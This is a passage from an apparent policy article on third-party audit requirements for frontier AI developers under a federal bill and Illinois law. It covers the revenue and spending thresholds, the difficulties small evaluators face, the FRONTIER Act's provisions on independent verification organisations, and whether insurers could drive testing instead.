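The June draft of the federal law had already drawn complaints from industry. One critic objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Audits do take money and engineers' time, and they may require a developer to show outsiders its most valuable secrets.

The thresholds remove most of the worry about small developers. A company with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the Illinois audit, and the heaviest federal duties would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion in three years. The greater risk may be that the rules miss a dangerous company. A new developer that had spent $3 billion training a very capable model but sold only $20 million of services would be subject to neither the Illinois audit nor the federal one, because both depend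 on revenue.

Small evaluators could have more trouble than small developers. Licences, security checks and professional certificates favour large consultancies that already have compliance departments. Kalkar and colleagues suggest scaling paperwork to an organisation's size, letting small specialists work together under one lead evaluator, and using part of a common fund to help newcomers. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialist work and would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem.

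### Could insurers do it instead?

Insurers that have to pay for AI accidents have their own reason to demand good tests, and they could charge careless developers more without any new law. Kalkar and colleagues expect insurers to use IVOs' findings when deciding what to cover, but give no example of an insurer that has made a frontier developer submit to outside testing.

Insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a company's chatbot giving customers wrong information, because insurers can learn from past claims. The catastrophes these laws address have no claims history and could cost more than an insurer could pay. Developers can also go uninsured unless a law or a customer requires cover.
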